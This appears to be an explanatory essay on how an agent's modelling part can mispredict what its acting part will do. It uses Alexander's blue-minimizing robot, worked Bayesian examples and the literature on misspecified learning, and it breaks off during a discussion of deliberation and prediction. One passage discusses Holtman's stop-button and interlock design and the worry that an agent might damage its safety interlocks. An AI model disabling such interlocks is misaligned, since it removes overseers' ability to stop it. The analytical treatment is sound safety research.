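# Self-prediction in agents whose acting part differs from the part that models them

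## An agent with a separate model of itself

Self-prediction is forecasting one's own actions. People do it whenever they make a plan or a promise, and an artificial agent that plans ahead has to assume something about what it will do later. In some agents, one component chooses the actions while another describes the agent and forecasts its behaviour. Although both components belong to the same agent, the description can fit everything the agent has done and still give the wrong next action, especially when the describing component treats the past actions as its own choices. Philosophers, psychologists and theorists of artificial agents have all encountered versions of this problem.

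### The robot that shoots at blue

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander described a simple version in *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (2011), a LessWrong post. His robot carries a camera and a laser on a turret. It moves forward a fixed distance, sweeps the camera round and averages the red, green and blue values of the pixels. If the blue value passes a threshold, the robot stops, fires at the place where the blue appeared, and moves on. The program does nothing else, though anyone watching would be tempted to say that the robot's purpose is to destroy blue objects.

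Alexander then supposes that the robot has human-level intelligence in a side module. The module cannot read the robot's program and can learn about the robot only by watching what it does. It may well conclude, as the onlookers did, that it is a blue-minimizer on a quest, and hold that belief with more feeling than they do.

He overturns this verdict with two new scenarios. In the first, a grey projector casts a hologram of a blue object into the room. On every visit, the robot ignores the projector because it isn't blue and fires at the hologram, with no effect. A machine trying to reduce the amount of blue would have destroyed the projector. Teaching the module how hologram projectors work changes nothing, because the robot goes on executing its code. In the second scenario, someone fits the robot with a lens that inverts colours, so that yellow things register as blue. The robot does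 nothing to prevent this unless the person approaching is wearing blue. Afterwards it doesn't correct for the lens, and it starts shooting yellow things. The module can tell that its vision is inverted and that the robot is hitting the wrong targets. It may feel ashamed and wonder why it no longer has the will to go after blue.

Alexander sends the robot to three advisers. One tells it that robots only pretend to care about blue, for the sake of status. Another, a caricature of the economist Robin Hanson, tells it that it contains two agents, one against blue and one against yellow. The last recommends special techniques for sticking to a goal. Alexander thinks each adviser is partly right, but that the underlying mistake was to call the robot a blue-minimizer at all, because it is "a behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer".

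In Alexander's story, the module tries and fails to explain what the robot has already done, but it never predicts anything. Its predictions would fail too. If asked outside the hologram room what the robot will do, the module would answer that it will leave the hologram alone and burn the projector, because the module believes itself a blue-minimizer and knows how projectors work. Instead, the robot fires at the hologram and leaves the projector alone. Replying to a reader below the post, Alexander makes the general point that predictions based on the robot's supposed goal can differ from predictions based on its program.

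The module could not have predicted its error from the earlier record. While the robot met only ordinary blue objects through a clear lens, "it shoots to get rid of blue" and "it shoots whatever registers as blue" predicted the same actions. The module's information about holograms made its forecast worse, because a module without that information would have classified the image as a solid blue object and correctly predicted a shot.

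Repeated visits would teach the module to expect the shot, at a speed that depends on how much weight it first gave the rival description. It is less clear that the module would learn the right lesson, because it could keep the goal and add an exception for holograms, which Alexander likens to overfitting a curve. The story of two agents has the same weakness. It fits a record of blue and yellow targets, but a reader could not predict from it that the robot would shoot at red objects if a lens made them look blue.

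### Terms

The scan-and-fire program is the robot's acting part, because its output determines what the robot does. The side module is its modelling part, because it holds and updates the robot's description of itself. When the module uses that description, here "I am a blue-minimizer", to explain or predict the robot's behaviour, the description is the robot's self-model.

A history is the sequence of actions taken and observations received so far, such as "moved forward, saw a grey wall, moved forward, saw a blue drum, fired". A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, after every history. The probability of action a after history h is written π(a | h). *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of the difficulties that arise for agents who are part of the world they act on, similarly describes the agent in the theoretical model AIXI, with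 each action a function of everything that came before it. The robot's own policy depends only on the latest image. The robot fires with probability 1 if the image has enough blue in it, and with probability 0 otherwise. A true blue-minimizer's policy would use the whole history, including anything the agent had learned about projectors. The two policies agree on every history that contains only ordinary objects but disagree on histories that contain a hologram.

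Different machinery can produce the same policy. In the comments on Alexander's post, Wei Dai imagined a robot that does plan. It represents the world as a flat grid of coloured cells, expects any blue cell it shoots to turn another colour, and dislikes blue cells. This robot would fire at the hologram too. Its self-model could correctly include a goal, and would predict well if that goal was about cells in the grid.

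Other readers disagreed about whether Alexander's original robot has a goal. One argued that it has a goal in the sense that a thermostat does, because it keeps the number of blue objects near zero in the surroundings its designers had in mind. On this view, holding a candle beside a thermostat fools the control system but doesn't show that it lacks a goal. Alexander thought a machine with a real goal would resist having that goal changed, whereas this robot would let anyone reprogram it. The disagreement matters less for prediction than it seems. Anyone on either side who knows the robot's policy can predict that it will shoot at the hologram. The thermostat comparison leads to wrong predictions only when someone applies it to surroundings where shooting at blue no longer removes anything blue.

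Self-attribution means recording an action as the product of one's own choice and reasons. After a shot, the module might write "the laser fired when the blue reading passed the threshold" or "I fired because I wanted that thing gone". Both entries describe the same event, but only the first can safely be used to predict what happens in the hologram room. In a later post, *The limits of introspection* (2011), Alexander argues that people attribute goals to themselves in the second way, using the same machinery they use to infer goals in others.

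An onlooker can also mistake the robot for a blue-minimizer, but a module that believes it chose the earlier shots will predict the next one by working out what it would choose now. That prediction will draw on all the module's knowledge and good sense, which had no part in producing the shots. The module also has less reason to look for another cause, because an action that one has chosen for a reason seems to need no other cause.

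### Whether the module controls anything

Alexander's description doesn't say how the module affects the robot's actions, if it does at all, and readers of *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* asked him about this. One asked whether the module could control the robot or could only watch and wonder why it had acted. Alexander answered that the robot was a metaphor for people, and that he would argue that thoughts and words are a by-product of the processes that determine behaviour. A second reader objected that this adds intelligence to the robot but gives it no influence over what the robot does. The first doubted that a wholly passive module made a strong metaphor, since people who misjudge their reasons may still have thoughts that affect what they do. Another counted thoughts among the processes that determine behaviour. Alexander replied that thoughts might be like the lines of code in a program,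 or like the messages, such as "50% complete", that a program prints while it runs. He leaned towards the messages, but conceded that so far he was only asserting a possibility.

The psychologist Daniel Wegner takes a position close to Alexander's in *Mind's Best Trick* (2003). He argues that the brain produces both the thought and the action, and the person then infers that the thought caused the action. Baumeister, Masicampo and Vohs defend the opposite view in *Conscious Thoughts and the Causation of Behavior* (2015). Much of the case against conscious control rests on Benjamin Libet's experiments, in which people moved a finger at a moment of their own choosing. Baumeister and his coauthors reply that even if consciousness did nothing in those experiments, little would follow about most human actions, which people often plan and which are rarely as meaningless as an arbitrary finger movement.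 The disagreement is partly about which of at least three possible arrangements of parts human beings have.

In the watching-only arrangement, the module observes and describes the acting part, which never consults it. Alexander describes the robot this way. The module is like a neighbour with a good view of the robot, and every self-attribution it makes is false. Its forecasts don't affect the robot's behaviour, so a mistaken forecast does no harm beyond being wrong, and the behaviour stays the same while the module learns.

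**Partial control.** Give the module a switch that sometimes lets its own choice through to the laser. On those occasions it is the acting part as well as the modelling part. Write c(h) for the probability that it has control after history h, m for the policy it follows when it does, and b for the policy of the built-in program. The robot as a whole then follows

π(a | h) = c(h) · m(a | h) + (1 − c(h)) · b(a | h).

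Some of the module's self-attributions are now correct, which makes the incorrect ones harder to detect. A module that assumes it chose every action in effect sets c(h) to 1. Suppose it holds the switch on one sweep in ten and would never choose to shoot at a hologram. It will predict no shots in the hologram room, but the robot will fire on nine sweeps in ten. To predict better, the module needs a record of which actions it controlled. A list of the actions alone is not enough, because when both policies favour firing, the shot looks the same whichever part was in charge.

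The module might not control any single shot but still change the program that fires over time. It could approve of some shots and disapprove of others, and its approval could act as a reward that gradually alters the program. Alexander came to allow for something similar in people, whose conscious approval of a behaviour mildly reinforces it. One of his readers had proposed a relevant experiment, in which people would repeat a form of words to see whether their actions changed, as football teams, governments and religions evidently expect. In *The blue minimising robot and model splintering*, Armstrong (2021) supposes that the robot itself learned to shoot because it was rewarded for blasting blue objects. It would then look like a blue-minimizer after all, though a poorly designed one. He also considers asking the algorithm to improve its own reward function as it learns more.

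If the modelling part also trains the acting part, a false self-model can become true. A module that describes the robot as caring about real blue objects, and rewards the acting part accordingly, may end up with a robot that burns projectors. The module's forecast error would then shrink because the behaviour changed to fit the description, so it would be a poor guide to how well the module originally understood the robot. Training also makes old records out of date. Last year's shots came from a policy the robot no longer follows, and a module that weighs them equally with last week's will be slow to register the changes it has caused.

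### Failures that a unified agent would share

Some self-predictions fail in any agent, even one in which a single component both chooses and describes. One reason is that a complete self-model would be too large. An agent is part of its world, as Demski and Garrabrant point out, so a fully detailed model of the world would have to contain a fully detailed model of the agent, which would be as big as the whole agent. This limits how detailed a self-model can be. A program can refer to its own complete source code through quining, and the rule that governs a large machine may be short (Alexander's fits in a sentence), but a finite memory cannot hold a full copy of its current contents and still have room for anything else.

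Lack of time can also keep an agent from predicting its own action. Demski and Garrabrant observe that an ideal Bayesian reasoner that knew its own source code should also know its own action, because it gives probability 1 to every logical truth. Actual reasoners have to work out what their source code implies. If the computation behind a decision is long, the agent may have no quicker way to learn what it will decide than to finish that computation.

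The remaining obstacle is contrariness, which more memory or time cannot remove. Suppose an agent hears a forecast of its next action, either "fire" or "hold", and always does the opposite. Let f(p) be the agent's action on hearing forecast p. Then f(fire) = hold and f(hold) = fire. A correct announced forecast would need f(p) = p, which neither forecast satisfies. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that a predictor facing such an agent must either be inaccurate or not reveal its prediction. They compare this to mapping a road still under construction when the builders will see the map and build the road to contradict it. The map could be accurate if the builders never saw it. Separate parts are an advantage here, because a modelling part can correctly predict a contrary agent if its forecasts never reach the acting part.

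Announcing a probability helps in some cases. Let q be the announced chance of firing and f(q) the chance that results. If f is continuous, the intermediate value theorem guarantees some q with f(q) = q, and announcing that q is correct. For example, if the agent fires with probability 1 − q, an announcement of one half is correct. But if the agent always fires when q is below one half and otherwise holds, f jumps at one half and no announcement is correct. Game theory uses related equilibria to deal with players who try to outguess each other. Reflective oracles extend this approach to programs that reason about one another, by randomising where any definite answer would make itself false.

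### Telling the cases apart

We can identify the kind of failure by giving the modelling part the acting part's true rule and enough time to work out what the rule outputs, then checking whether the error disappears.

Having the correct rule is enough for the module in Alexander's robot. If it has the rule about the blue threshold, it will predict on the first visit, without further observation, that the robot will shoot at the hologram and at yellow things seen through the lens. Its earlier errors came from having the wrong rule. The correct rule doesn't help the contrary agent's module, which can have the rule "do the opposite of the announcement" and trace every consequence, but will still announce something false. An agent whose rule is too large for its own memory fails before the test can start, and a unified agent would fail in that way too.

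A fair test needs some care. If the acting part behaves partly at random, the module can at best get the probabilities right, and some individual forecasts will still be wrong, so the test should check whether shots forecast at 70 per cent happen about 70 per cent of the time. Under partial control, the module also needs to know when it controls the switch, because the acting part's rule will not tell it what it is about to choose on those occasions. If training is under way, the module needs the current rule. It must also use the rule to make its forecasts. If it reads the program and accepts it as the acting part's program, but still forecasts from what a sensible blue-minimizer would do in the hologram room, it will be as wrong as before.

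## How crediting oneself with past actions leads to wrong predictions

An agent can arrive at a confident and mistaken forecast of its own behaviour by steps that each look reasonable:

1. The modelling part has a record of what the agent did and of the circumstances in which it did it.
2. It takes the recorded actions to be the choices of someone who knows what it knows and acts for reasons it would accept.
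3. A different rule produced the actions, but in every recorded case the rule and the reasons led to the same action.
4. A new case arises in which they lead to different actions.
5. The modelling part forecasts what the reasons recommend, and the acting part follows its rule.

If all five steps hold, the forecast is wrong. Some of them hold more easily than others.

### Where the argument can fail

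A log of past actions does not by itself lead an agent to wrong predictions. In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, a proposal for safer planning agents, Holtman (2021) imagines giving an agent a second learning system that learns the agent's own policy. Each entry in the agent's log pairs a situation with the action the agent took there, which makes it a sample of the policy. The second system can fit these samples without any assumption about who chose the actions or why. But the samples come only from histories the agent has been through, so the system must generalize to predict what the agent would do in others.

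Ascribing the actions to a chooser is often a good way to extend the pattern. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) gives the example of the policy network in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The network can play at a high level without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it would be mostly a long list of apparently arbitrary weights, whereas "it wants to win" is short and gives an opponent a good idea of what to expect. A modelling part may therefore predict better if it credits its acting part with a goal. Its predictions start to go wrong when it also assumes that the acting part shares its knowledge, as the module in Alexander's robot does with what it knows about holograms.

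A goal can also fit behaviour so loosely that it can't be used to predict anything. Holtman defines a reward function that equals 1 whenever the agent does what its policy specifies and 0 otherwise. Any behaviour is rational by that standard. A modelling part that adjusts the goal after every surprise, so that it can keep crediting itself with the actions, is moving toward a goal like this. It will learn nothing about the next action from the goal that it didn't already know from the policy.

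The rule and the reasons agreed in the past partly because designers write or train a program to get certain results in certain surroundings. The robot's designers presumably chose a blue threshold because they wanted it to shoot blue things. While the surroundings stay the same, a rule that works will usually agree with the reasons for having it. The modelling part can't tell from this agreement how closely the rule would match the reasons in other surroundings.

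For a false self-model to cause wrong predictions, the new case also has to come up. A robot that only ever encounters blue drums can have a false self-model and still predict its own actions correctly. The module can't estimate from its records how often its predictions will be wrong, because the records contain no information about how often holograms will appear in future.

### The robot in numbers

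The figures in this example about Alexander's robot are invented. The module assigns probabilities to two descriptions of the robot. It credits itself with the past shots and gives a probability of 0.9 to the description that the robot fires when firing will reduce the amount of blue. It gives a probability of 0.1 to the description that the robot fires at any blue reading. Under both descriptions, the robot makes a mistake 5% of the time and does the opposite of what the description calls for.

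At a solid blue drum, both descriptions assign a probability of 0.95 to the robot shooting. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of the probabilities they assigned to what happened. If the robot shoots, the ratio is 0.95/0.95 = 1, and if it mistakenly doesn't, the ratio is 0.05/0.05 = 1, so the odds stay at 9 to 1 either way. After a million such drums, the module has an excellent forecasting record, but its odds are still 9 to 1.

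Now the robot enters the hologram room. Firing won't reduce the blue, so the goal description gives a shot only 0.05, while the blue-reading description gives it 0.95. The module's forecast is

0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.14.

The true rate is 0.95. Each time the robot fires, the odds on the goal description are multiplied by 0.05/0.95, or 1/19, so they fall from 9:1 to 9:19 after one shot and to 9:361 after two.

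| Hologram shots so far | Probability of the goal description | Forecast of a shot next time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.93 |

This module recovers quickly because it gave the real rule some probability from the start. If it had started with a probability of 0.99 for the goal, one shot would have lowered that to 0.84 and a second to 0.22. Bayes' rule cannot lower a probability of exactly 1, so a module that started there would never recover. Self-attribution raises the starting probability because it makes the module less likely to look for a rival description.

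### Shots the module disowns

The recovery also depends on the module counting the hologram shots as evidence. Shooting at a hologram looks pointless to a module that models itself as a blue-minimizer, so the module may attribute the shot to a glitch or dismiss it as "not really me". If it excludes every hologram visit, the probability of the goal description stays at 0.9 and the forecast stays at 0.14, no matter how many times the robot fires.

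Selective dismissal does more damage. Suppose the module ignores the shots but counts the visits on which the robot held its fire, because those seem to show its true self. The robot slips and holds its fire about once in twenty visits. Counting that one hold multiplies the odds on the goal description by 0.95/0.05 = 19, from 9:1 to 171:1. After twenty visits and nineteen shots, the probability of the goal description has risen from 0.90 to 0.994, and the predicted probability of a shot has fallen from 0.14 to about 0.055.

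People credit themselves in a similar way. *Behavioral Economics for Human-in-the-loop Control Systems Design* (2020) describes an early experiment in which teachers credited their pupils' successes to their own teaching and blamed the pupils for failures. It reports a similar pattern among overconfident investors, who grow more overconfident after successes. They blame losses on the economy or bad luck, which leaves their overconfidence unchanged, so it can only rise.

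Blaming an outside cause can also distort what a learner believes about that cause. The economists Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack modelled a person who overrates their own ability and whose output also depends on some outside condition. *How Do Expectations Affect Learning About Fundamentals?* (2020), which tests the model experimentally, explains that this person always gets less output than expected and attributes the whole shortfall to the outside condition. They then choose an action suited to a worse condition than the real one, which lowers their output further. Their beliefs about the condition become less accurate as they learn. When people underrate themselves, the process is self-correcting. *Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts* (2021) also finds overconfidence more stable than underconfidence, in a version where the outside condition is a teammate's ability and the person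 can switch to another model of the situation.

The robot's module might conclude that its laser misfires near projectors. It would then predict the hologram shots fairly well. But once someone fitted the colour-inverting lens, the module would expect the robot not to shoot yellow things, since no projector would be nearby to cause a misfire.

The module can disown an action and still use it as evidence. One reader of *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* argued that people have no duty to adopt the goals their automatic behaviour suggests if, on reflection, they want something else. That seems right about what to value, but a forecast is about what the laser will do, so a module that rejects the hologram shots still has to expect more of them.

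### Two parts that share control

So far the module has controlled nothing, and all its credit has been false. When control passes back and forth, as in economists' models of a planner and a doer inside one person, some of the credit is deserved. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an agent receives requests for help. Its deliberating part helps in 90% of the cases it decides, and its habitual part helps in 30%. If the deliberating part decides 80% of the cases, the agent helps at a rate of

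0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78.

Then the agent gets busier, and the deliberating part decides only 20% of the cases. The rate drops to

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42,

although neither part has changed its ways. Three self-models give these forecasts:

| Self-model | Forecast before the change | Forecast after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Extrapolates the past rate | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Simulates only the deliberating part | 0.90 | 0.90 |
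| Tracks which part is in charge | 0.78 | 0.42 |
| *True rate* | *0.78* | *0.42* |

The self-model that simulates only the deliberating part makes the mistake described at the start of the section. It predicts that the agent will do what it has reason to do, but the agent often acts without deliberating. Its forecasts are 12 percentage points too high even before the change, so a modelling part that checked them against the record could catch the error. Extrapolation's error is harder to catch because its forecasts are perfectly calibrated before the change and miss by 36 points only afterwards.

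The overall rate of 0.78 is not enough to track which part is in charge. A deliberating part in charge 60% of the time, paired with a habitual part that helps in 60% of its cases, would produce the same 0.78, but the rate would be 0.66 instead of 0.42 once the deliberating part's control fell to 20%. The modelling part needs a record of which part decided each case and some way of telling that the balance has changed. Even a rough estimate of the new balance helps. If the modelling part guessed that the deliberating part now decided half the cases, it would forecast 0.60, which is half as far from 0.42 as the extrapolated 0.78.

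### More data from the old conditions

A longer record would not correct the robot's forecasts, because the two descriptions do equally well on every drum. For the agent that shares control, a longer record may also fail to help because none of the hypotheses its modelling part considers is correct. Statisticians and learning theorists use the term realizability for the condition that the true process is among the hypotheses the learner considers. A modelling part that assumes a single chooser with a fixed rate of helping does not meet this condition, because the real rate depends on who is in charge.

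Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, studied a Bayesian learner in this position and showed that, under certain conditions, its belief ends up confined to a limited set of hypotheses. These are the hypotheses closest to the data in a particular sense, a connection that *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (2017) credits to Berk's paper. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) extends the result to much larger families of hypotheses.

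The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For an agent that really helps at rate p, the divergence of a hypothesised rate θ is

K(θ) = p ln(p/θ) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − θ)).

This is zero when θ = p and grows as θ moves away from p. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, use a learner with just two hypotheses to explain why this divergence determines which one the learner comes to believe. Each observation multiplies the odds between the hypotheses by a ratio of probabilities, so the logarithms of the ratios add up. By the law of large numbers, the average logarithm approaches the difference between the two divergences. After t observations, the odds of θ₁ against θ₂ are therefore multiplied by roughly exp(t × [K(θ₂) − K(θ₁)]). However small the difference, the probability of the hypothesis with the larger divergence eventually goes to zero, even if the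 other hypothesis is also false.

Suppose the modelling part considers only two descriptions of the agent, a reliable helper with a rate of 0.90 and a half-hearted one with a rate of 0.60. The true rate is 0.78, which gives K(0.90) = 0.062 and K(0.60) = 0.073. If the modelling part starts with even odds and the agent helps in 78 cases out of 100, the odds move to about 3 to 1 for the reliable helper. At 780 out of 1,000, they are about 80,000 to 1. The modelling part is then almost certain that the agent helps 90% of the time, even though it has helped in only 78% of cases.

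A modelling part that allows any fixed rate does better on the old data and settles on 0.78. If it starts with all rates equally likely, the standard deviation of its belief is about 0.04 after 100 cases and 0.004 after 10,000. But the 0.78 rate holds only while the deliberating part decides 80% of the cases. If that share falls and the rate drops to 0.42, the old cases keep the forecast too high. After n cases from the old conditions and m from the new, the forecast is about (0.78n + 0.42m)/(n + m). To come within 0.05 of the new rate, the modelling part needs roughly 6.2 new cases for each old one, which means 620 new cases after 100 old ones and 62,000 after 10,000.

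The learner also fits some situations better than others. Esponda and Pouzo weight the divergence by how often each situation and action comes up. They note that the data therefore don't restrict beliefs about actions the learner never takes, beyond what its family of hypotheses already rules out. In one of their examples, a monopolist can charge a price of 2, which sells 34 units on average, or a price of 10, which sells 2. It assumes a straight-line demand curve, but the lines it considers don't include the right one. In equilibrium it charges the low price 35 times in 36 and predicts about 33.3 sales at the low price and 6.7 at the high one. Its prediction is off by less than one unit at the price it nearly always charges, and by more than four at the price it rarely charges. We should expect self-models to be uneven in the same way, forecasting well in conditions that are common in the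 record and poorly elsewhere.

In another of their examples, an instructor takes credit for changes she didn't cause. She watches a student perform, praises or criticises the student, and watches a second performance. The two performances are independent, and her comments have no effect, but she believes that the second performance equals the first plus an effect of her comment plus chance. Poor performances tend to come before better ones, and good performances before worse ones, because extreme results are rare. If she starts by criticising everything below average and praising everything above it, she will conclude that criticism improves the next performance by about 0.8 standard deviations and that praise harms it by the same amount. Observing more students will make her more confident in this conclusion. She ends up criticising even some above-average performances, although doing so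 hurts her reputation.

Considering a wider range of hypotheses corrects this error. If the instructor had allowed for the possibility that only part of the first performance carries over into the second, she would have learned from the same observations that none of it does and that her comments make no difference. Likewise, a modelling part that allowed for two deciders, and noted which one decided each case, could learn both their rates from a record of the same length.

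The instructor's beliefs also affect what she does next, and therefore the data she learns from. Berk's result covers learners who only observe, so it is enough for a module that only observes the robot. A module that controls or trains the robot needs Esponda and Pouzo's extension, which covers learners whose own actions produce their data, provided their behaviour settles down.

Learners don't always settle on the closest hypothesis. Berk found that several hypotheses can tie for closest, and that belief may then never converge to a fixed mixture of them. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) describes a learner with two equally bad hypotheses, which at any given time has a fair chance of being strongly convinced that one is better. It also cites a classification problem, studied by Grünwald and Langford, in which the learner forever keeps most of its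 belief on bad hypotheses but keeps changing which one it favours.

### If both parts are the agent

Someone might object that the credit was never false, because the "I" in the module's report "I fired" can refer to the whole robot, program included, and the robot did fire. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) gives this objection some support. It defines an agent as a system that has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its outputs to its inputs in pursuit of that goal, and it argues that whether a system counts as an agent depends on prior choices about how to describe it. The shots come from inside the boundary if we draw it around the whole robot, but from outside if we draw it around the module alone.

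The objection is right about the word "I", but the mistaken forecast comes from inferring "I did it for the reasons I have now" from "I did it". Someone who locks the front door out of habit can truthfully take credit for locking it, but would be unwise to predict whether they will lock it tomorrow by asking whether the house will contain anything worth stealing. The agent in the helping example deserves credit for every case in which it helped, whichever part decided, but a forecast of 0.90 is still too high. The robot will fire at the hologram 95% of the time, wherever we draw the boundary.

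In a more elaborate case, one of Holtman's designs has a stop button and other safety interlocks, but the agent plans in an imagined world where the interlocks have no effect. It then carries out the plan in the real world unless an interlock has stopped it. Holtman rejects the argument that a clever enough agent will try to remove the interlocks because it wants reward and they stand in the way. He says this treats the planner and the agent in the real world as the same agent, when only the planner has that reward function. The planner and the interlocks are parts of one machine, so "the agent" covers both, but it is still a mistake to assume that the planner takes the interlocks' effects into account. Holtman admits that the agent could damage its interlocks for other reasons, such as errors in its learned model of the world, so the worry may be justified even though this argument for it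 is wrong.

### What a good learner could recover from the record

A more technical objection is that the module in these examples is a poor learner, and that a good one would infer the real rule. Orseau and colleagues discuss a learner that comes close to the ideal. It starts by giving some weight to every computable rule from inputs to outputs, with more weight on rules that have shorter descriptions. Its surprise at an outcome is log(1/p), where p is the probability it gave that outcome. If the true rule has initial weight w, the learner's total surprise never exceeds that of someone who knew the rule from the start by more than log(1/w).

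The same bound applies to the robot's module, which gave the true rule a weight of 0.1, so its total excess surprise cannot exceed log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits. If the robot fires on every visit to the hologram room, the first shot accounts for 2.76 of those bits, the second for 0.52, and all later shots together for about 0.04, while the drums add nothing. The objection is therefore correct about the long run. But the bound limits only the total, most of which comes from the first case where the rule and the reasons predict different actions. If the module's mistake in that case is serious, learning quickly afterwards helps little.

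The bound also requires the true rule to be among the hypotheses. In a small test by Orseau and colleagues, an object in a grid world headed for a magenta balloon and then turned towards a green one. The researchers compared how well different families of hypotheses explained its path, using a score where lower is better. Agents with one fixed goal scored 92.1 and simple reactive devices scored 64.5, so a learner choosing between those families would have classified the object as a device. When the researchers allowed the agents to switch goals, the agents' score for the same path fell to 30.3, and the learner became virtually certain that the object was an agent.

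Even a perfect learner with an unlimited record of an agent's behaviour may be unable to predict its next action. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, imagine an AI system that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1, for a disease that blood pressure also affects. The system has learned exactly how often each combination of blood pressure and outcome follows each treatment. It must then treat patients who take a second drug that holds their blood pressure at a set level. The paper gives two models of the world that match every frequency in the original clinic. Under the first, the new patients do well 80% of the time on treatment 1 and 20% on treatment 0; under the second, the figures are 40% and 80%. The system will choose treatment 1 if it has learned the first model and treatment 0 if it has learned the second, but no matter how much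 data from the original clinic an observer has, they cannot determine which model it has learned.

In this example, the observer knows what counts as working and assumes that the system picks whatever it expects to work best. The robot's module has less information, because it cannot assume that it knows even the goal. Bellot and colleagues prove that if the designers tell the system only that something has changed, and not how, the observer cannot rule out any choice.

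They also prove that records from several environments narrow the range of possible choices when the environments differ in relevant ways. The robot's module learns more from one counted visit to the hologram room than from a million drums.

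## Deciding what to do and predicting what one will do

So far the robot's module has been able to predict the robot's actions only from its records. People can also form beliefs about their future actions by deciding what to do. Someone who has decided to take the early train can tell a friend which train to meet without checking how often they have caught it before.

### Two routes to the same belief

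Two players may both believe that they will lose tomorrow's match, one because the opponent is better and the other because they have decided to lose on purpose. Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, a draft paper for the Aristotelian Society, uses this case to separate two questions. The pessimist asks *whether I will lose*, a question one could ask about anybody, and answers it with evidence. The cheat asks *whether to lose* and answers with considerations in favour of losing. The cheat forms both an intention and a belief about the future that doesn't rest on evidence of what is likely, which philosophers call practical knowledge. Hieronymi finds the distinction in G. E. M. Anscombe and Stuart Hampshire, and takes the image of two routes to belief from Hampshire.

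People usually work out what they will do by deciding what to do, without noticing that they are doing this. *Heart of DARCness* (Liu and Price, 2019) quotes the philosopher Richard Moran on someone who asks "What am I going to do now?" Moran says that in the normal situation of free action, this person considers what is good, desirable or feasible and doesn't study their own psychology. He calls the question of what one will do "transparent" to the question of what to do. He also allows that a person may sometimes have a purely predictive basis for knowing what they will do.

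The robot's module uses this method when it predicts that it will not fire at the hologram. The method would be excellent if the module controlled the laser.

Deciding what to do gives the module knowledge of what the robot will do only if the decision causes the action. Suppose the module decides to fire at a blue drum and the robot fires. The module's belief was true, but the robot would have fired even if the module had decided against it. The module may still know from evidence that the robot will fire at drums, because it has seen the robot do so many times. If the module controls one sweep in ten, and the built-in program fires at holograms 95% of the time, then a decision to hold fire matches what the robot does 14.5% of the time (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.145).

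Requiring perfect control would be too strict, since strikes and illness also stop people from doing what they have ordinarily decided to do. Hieronymi suggests that people are entitled by default to rely on their own agency. Until something shows them wrong, they may go straight from their reasons for doing something to the belief that they will do it. The module should lose this entitlement after the first visit to the hologram room.

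### Certainty without loss of control

In 1958 Hampshire and the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that deciding what to do and predicting what one will do exclude each other. In *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning*, White quotes their claim that a man who predicts his own actions with certainty by induction implies that those actions are to some degree involuntary.

Hieronymi tests this idea with a case she adapted from Christine Korsgaard. A volunteer in a psychology experiment lets neuroscientists implant a chip that controls the volunteer's thoughts and, through them, behaviour. The scientists promise not to make the volunteer do anything out of character and announce that they will send the volunteer for a walk at lunchtime. The volunteer believes them and predicts the walk, but the prediction alone doesn't make the volunteer walk. For the volunteer to walk intentionally, the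 scientists must make the volunteer decide to walk, and the volunteer will base that decision on some reason for walking. The prediction itself can supply a reason, because the volunteer may prefer to go now rather than wait.

In another version, someone who keeps skipping their morning walk pays the scientists to use the chip to make them decide, at 7:30 every day, to go. One cold morning before 7:30, they look at the weather and the warm coffee and decide to stay on the couch, but they remain confident that the scientists will change their mind. At 7:30 they think "eh, fine" and go. Until 7:30, they have decided to stay but correctly predict that they will go, because the chip controls the later decision regardless of how they see the weather now.

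Alexander's robot fires without any decision by its module. But the chip works by producing a decision, so the walker can truthfully say afterwards, "I decided to go." Self-attribution would still mislead a walker who tried to predict tomorrow's walk by asking whether walking seemed attractive today.

Hieronymi is mainly interested in happier cases, where people predict that they will do what they think they should do. Suppose someone is considering adopting a child, and their best friend is sure that they will. They trust the friend and come to believe it too, though they haven't decided and don't yet see the reasons the way the friend expects them to. They don't have to forget the prediction to choose, and their confidence in it can only grow as they work towards the decision.

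She contrasts the prospective parent, who is certain about something that depends on their own choice, with a person whose genetic condition carries a 30% chance of a terminal illness that no decision of theirs can make more or less likely. Deciding about an outcome is pointless when one cannot affect it, and one can be unable to affect an outcome without being certain of it. Hampshire and Hart's inference from certainty to involuntariness therefore fails. The robot's module can't affect the hologram shots, so it should plan around them, as Hieronymi recommends we do with our eventual deaths.

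### Whether deliberation excludes prediction

Some decision theorists hold that people who are deciding what to do should not have a probability for what they will choose. Isaac Levi's slogan for this is that deliberation crowds out prediction, and Wolfgang Spohn argued for something similar in 1977. In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi (2007) takes two versions of the thesis from his critic Wlodek Rabinowicz. On the weak version, a person who is choosing gives no option a probability of 0 or 1, and on the strong version, they give the options no probabilities.

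Levi amends the weak version to require only that every option remain a serious possibility. An outcome can have probability 0 and still be seriously possible. If someone tossed a fair coin forever, the probability of the share of heads not approaching one half would be 0, but it could still happen.

He supports the strong thesis with an argument about betting. To put invented numbers on it, suppose that tea is worth 10 to someone and coffee is worth 7. While they are choosing, a bookmaker offers a bet that costs 4 and pays 5 if they choose tea. They now have four options:

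| | Take the bet | Refuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Choose tea | 10 + 5 − 4 = 11 | 10 |
| Choose coffee | 7 − 4 = 3 | 7 |

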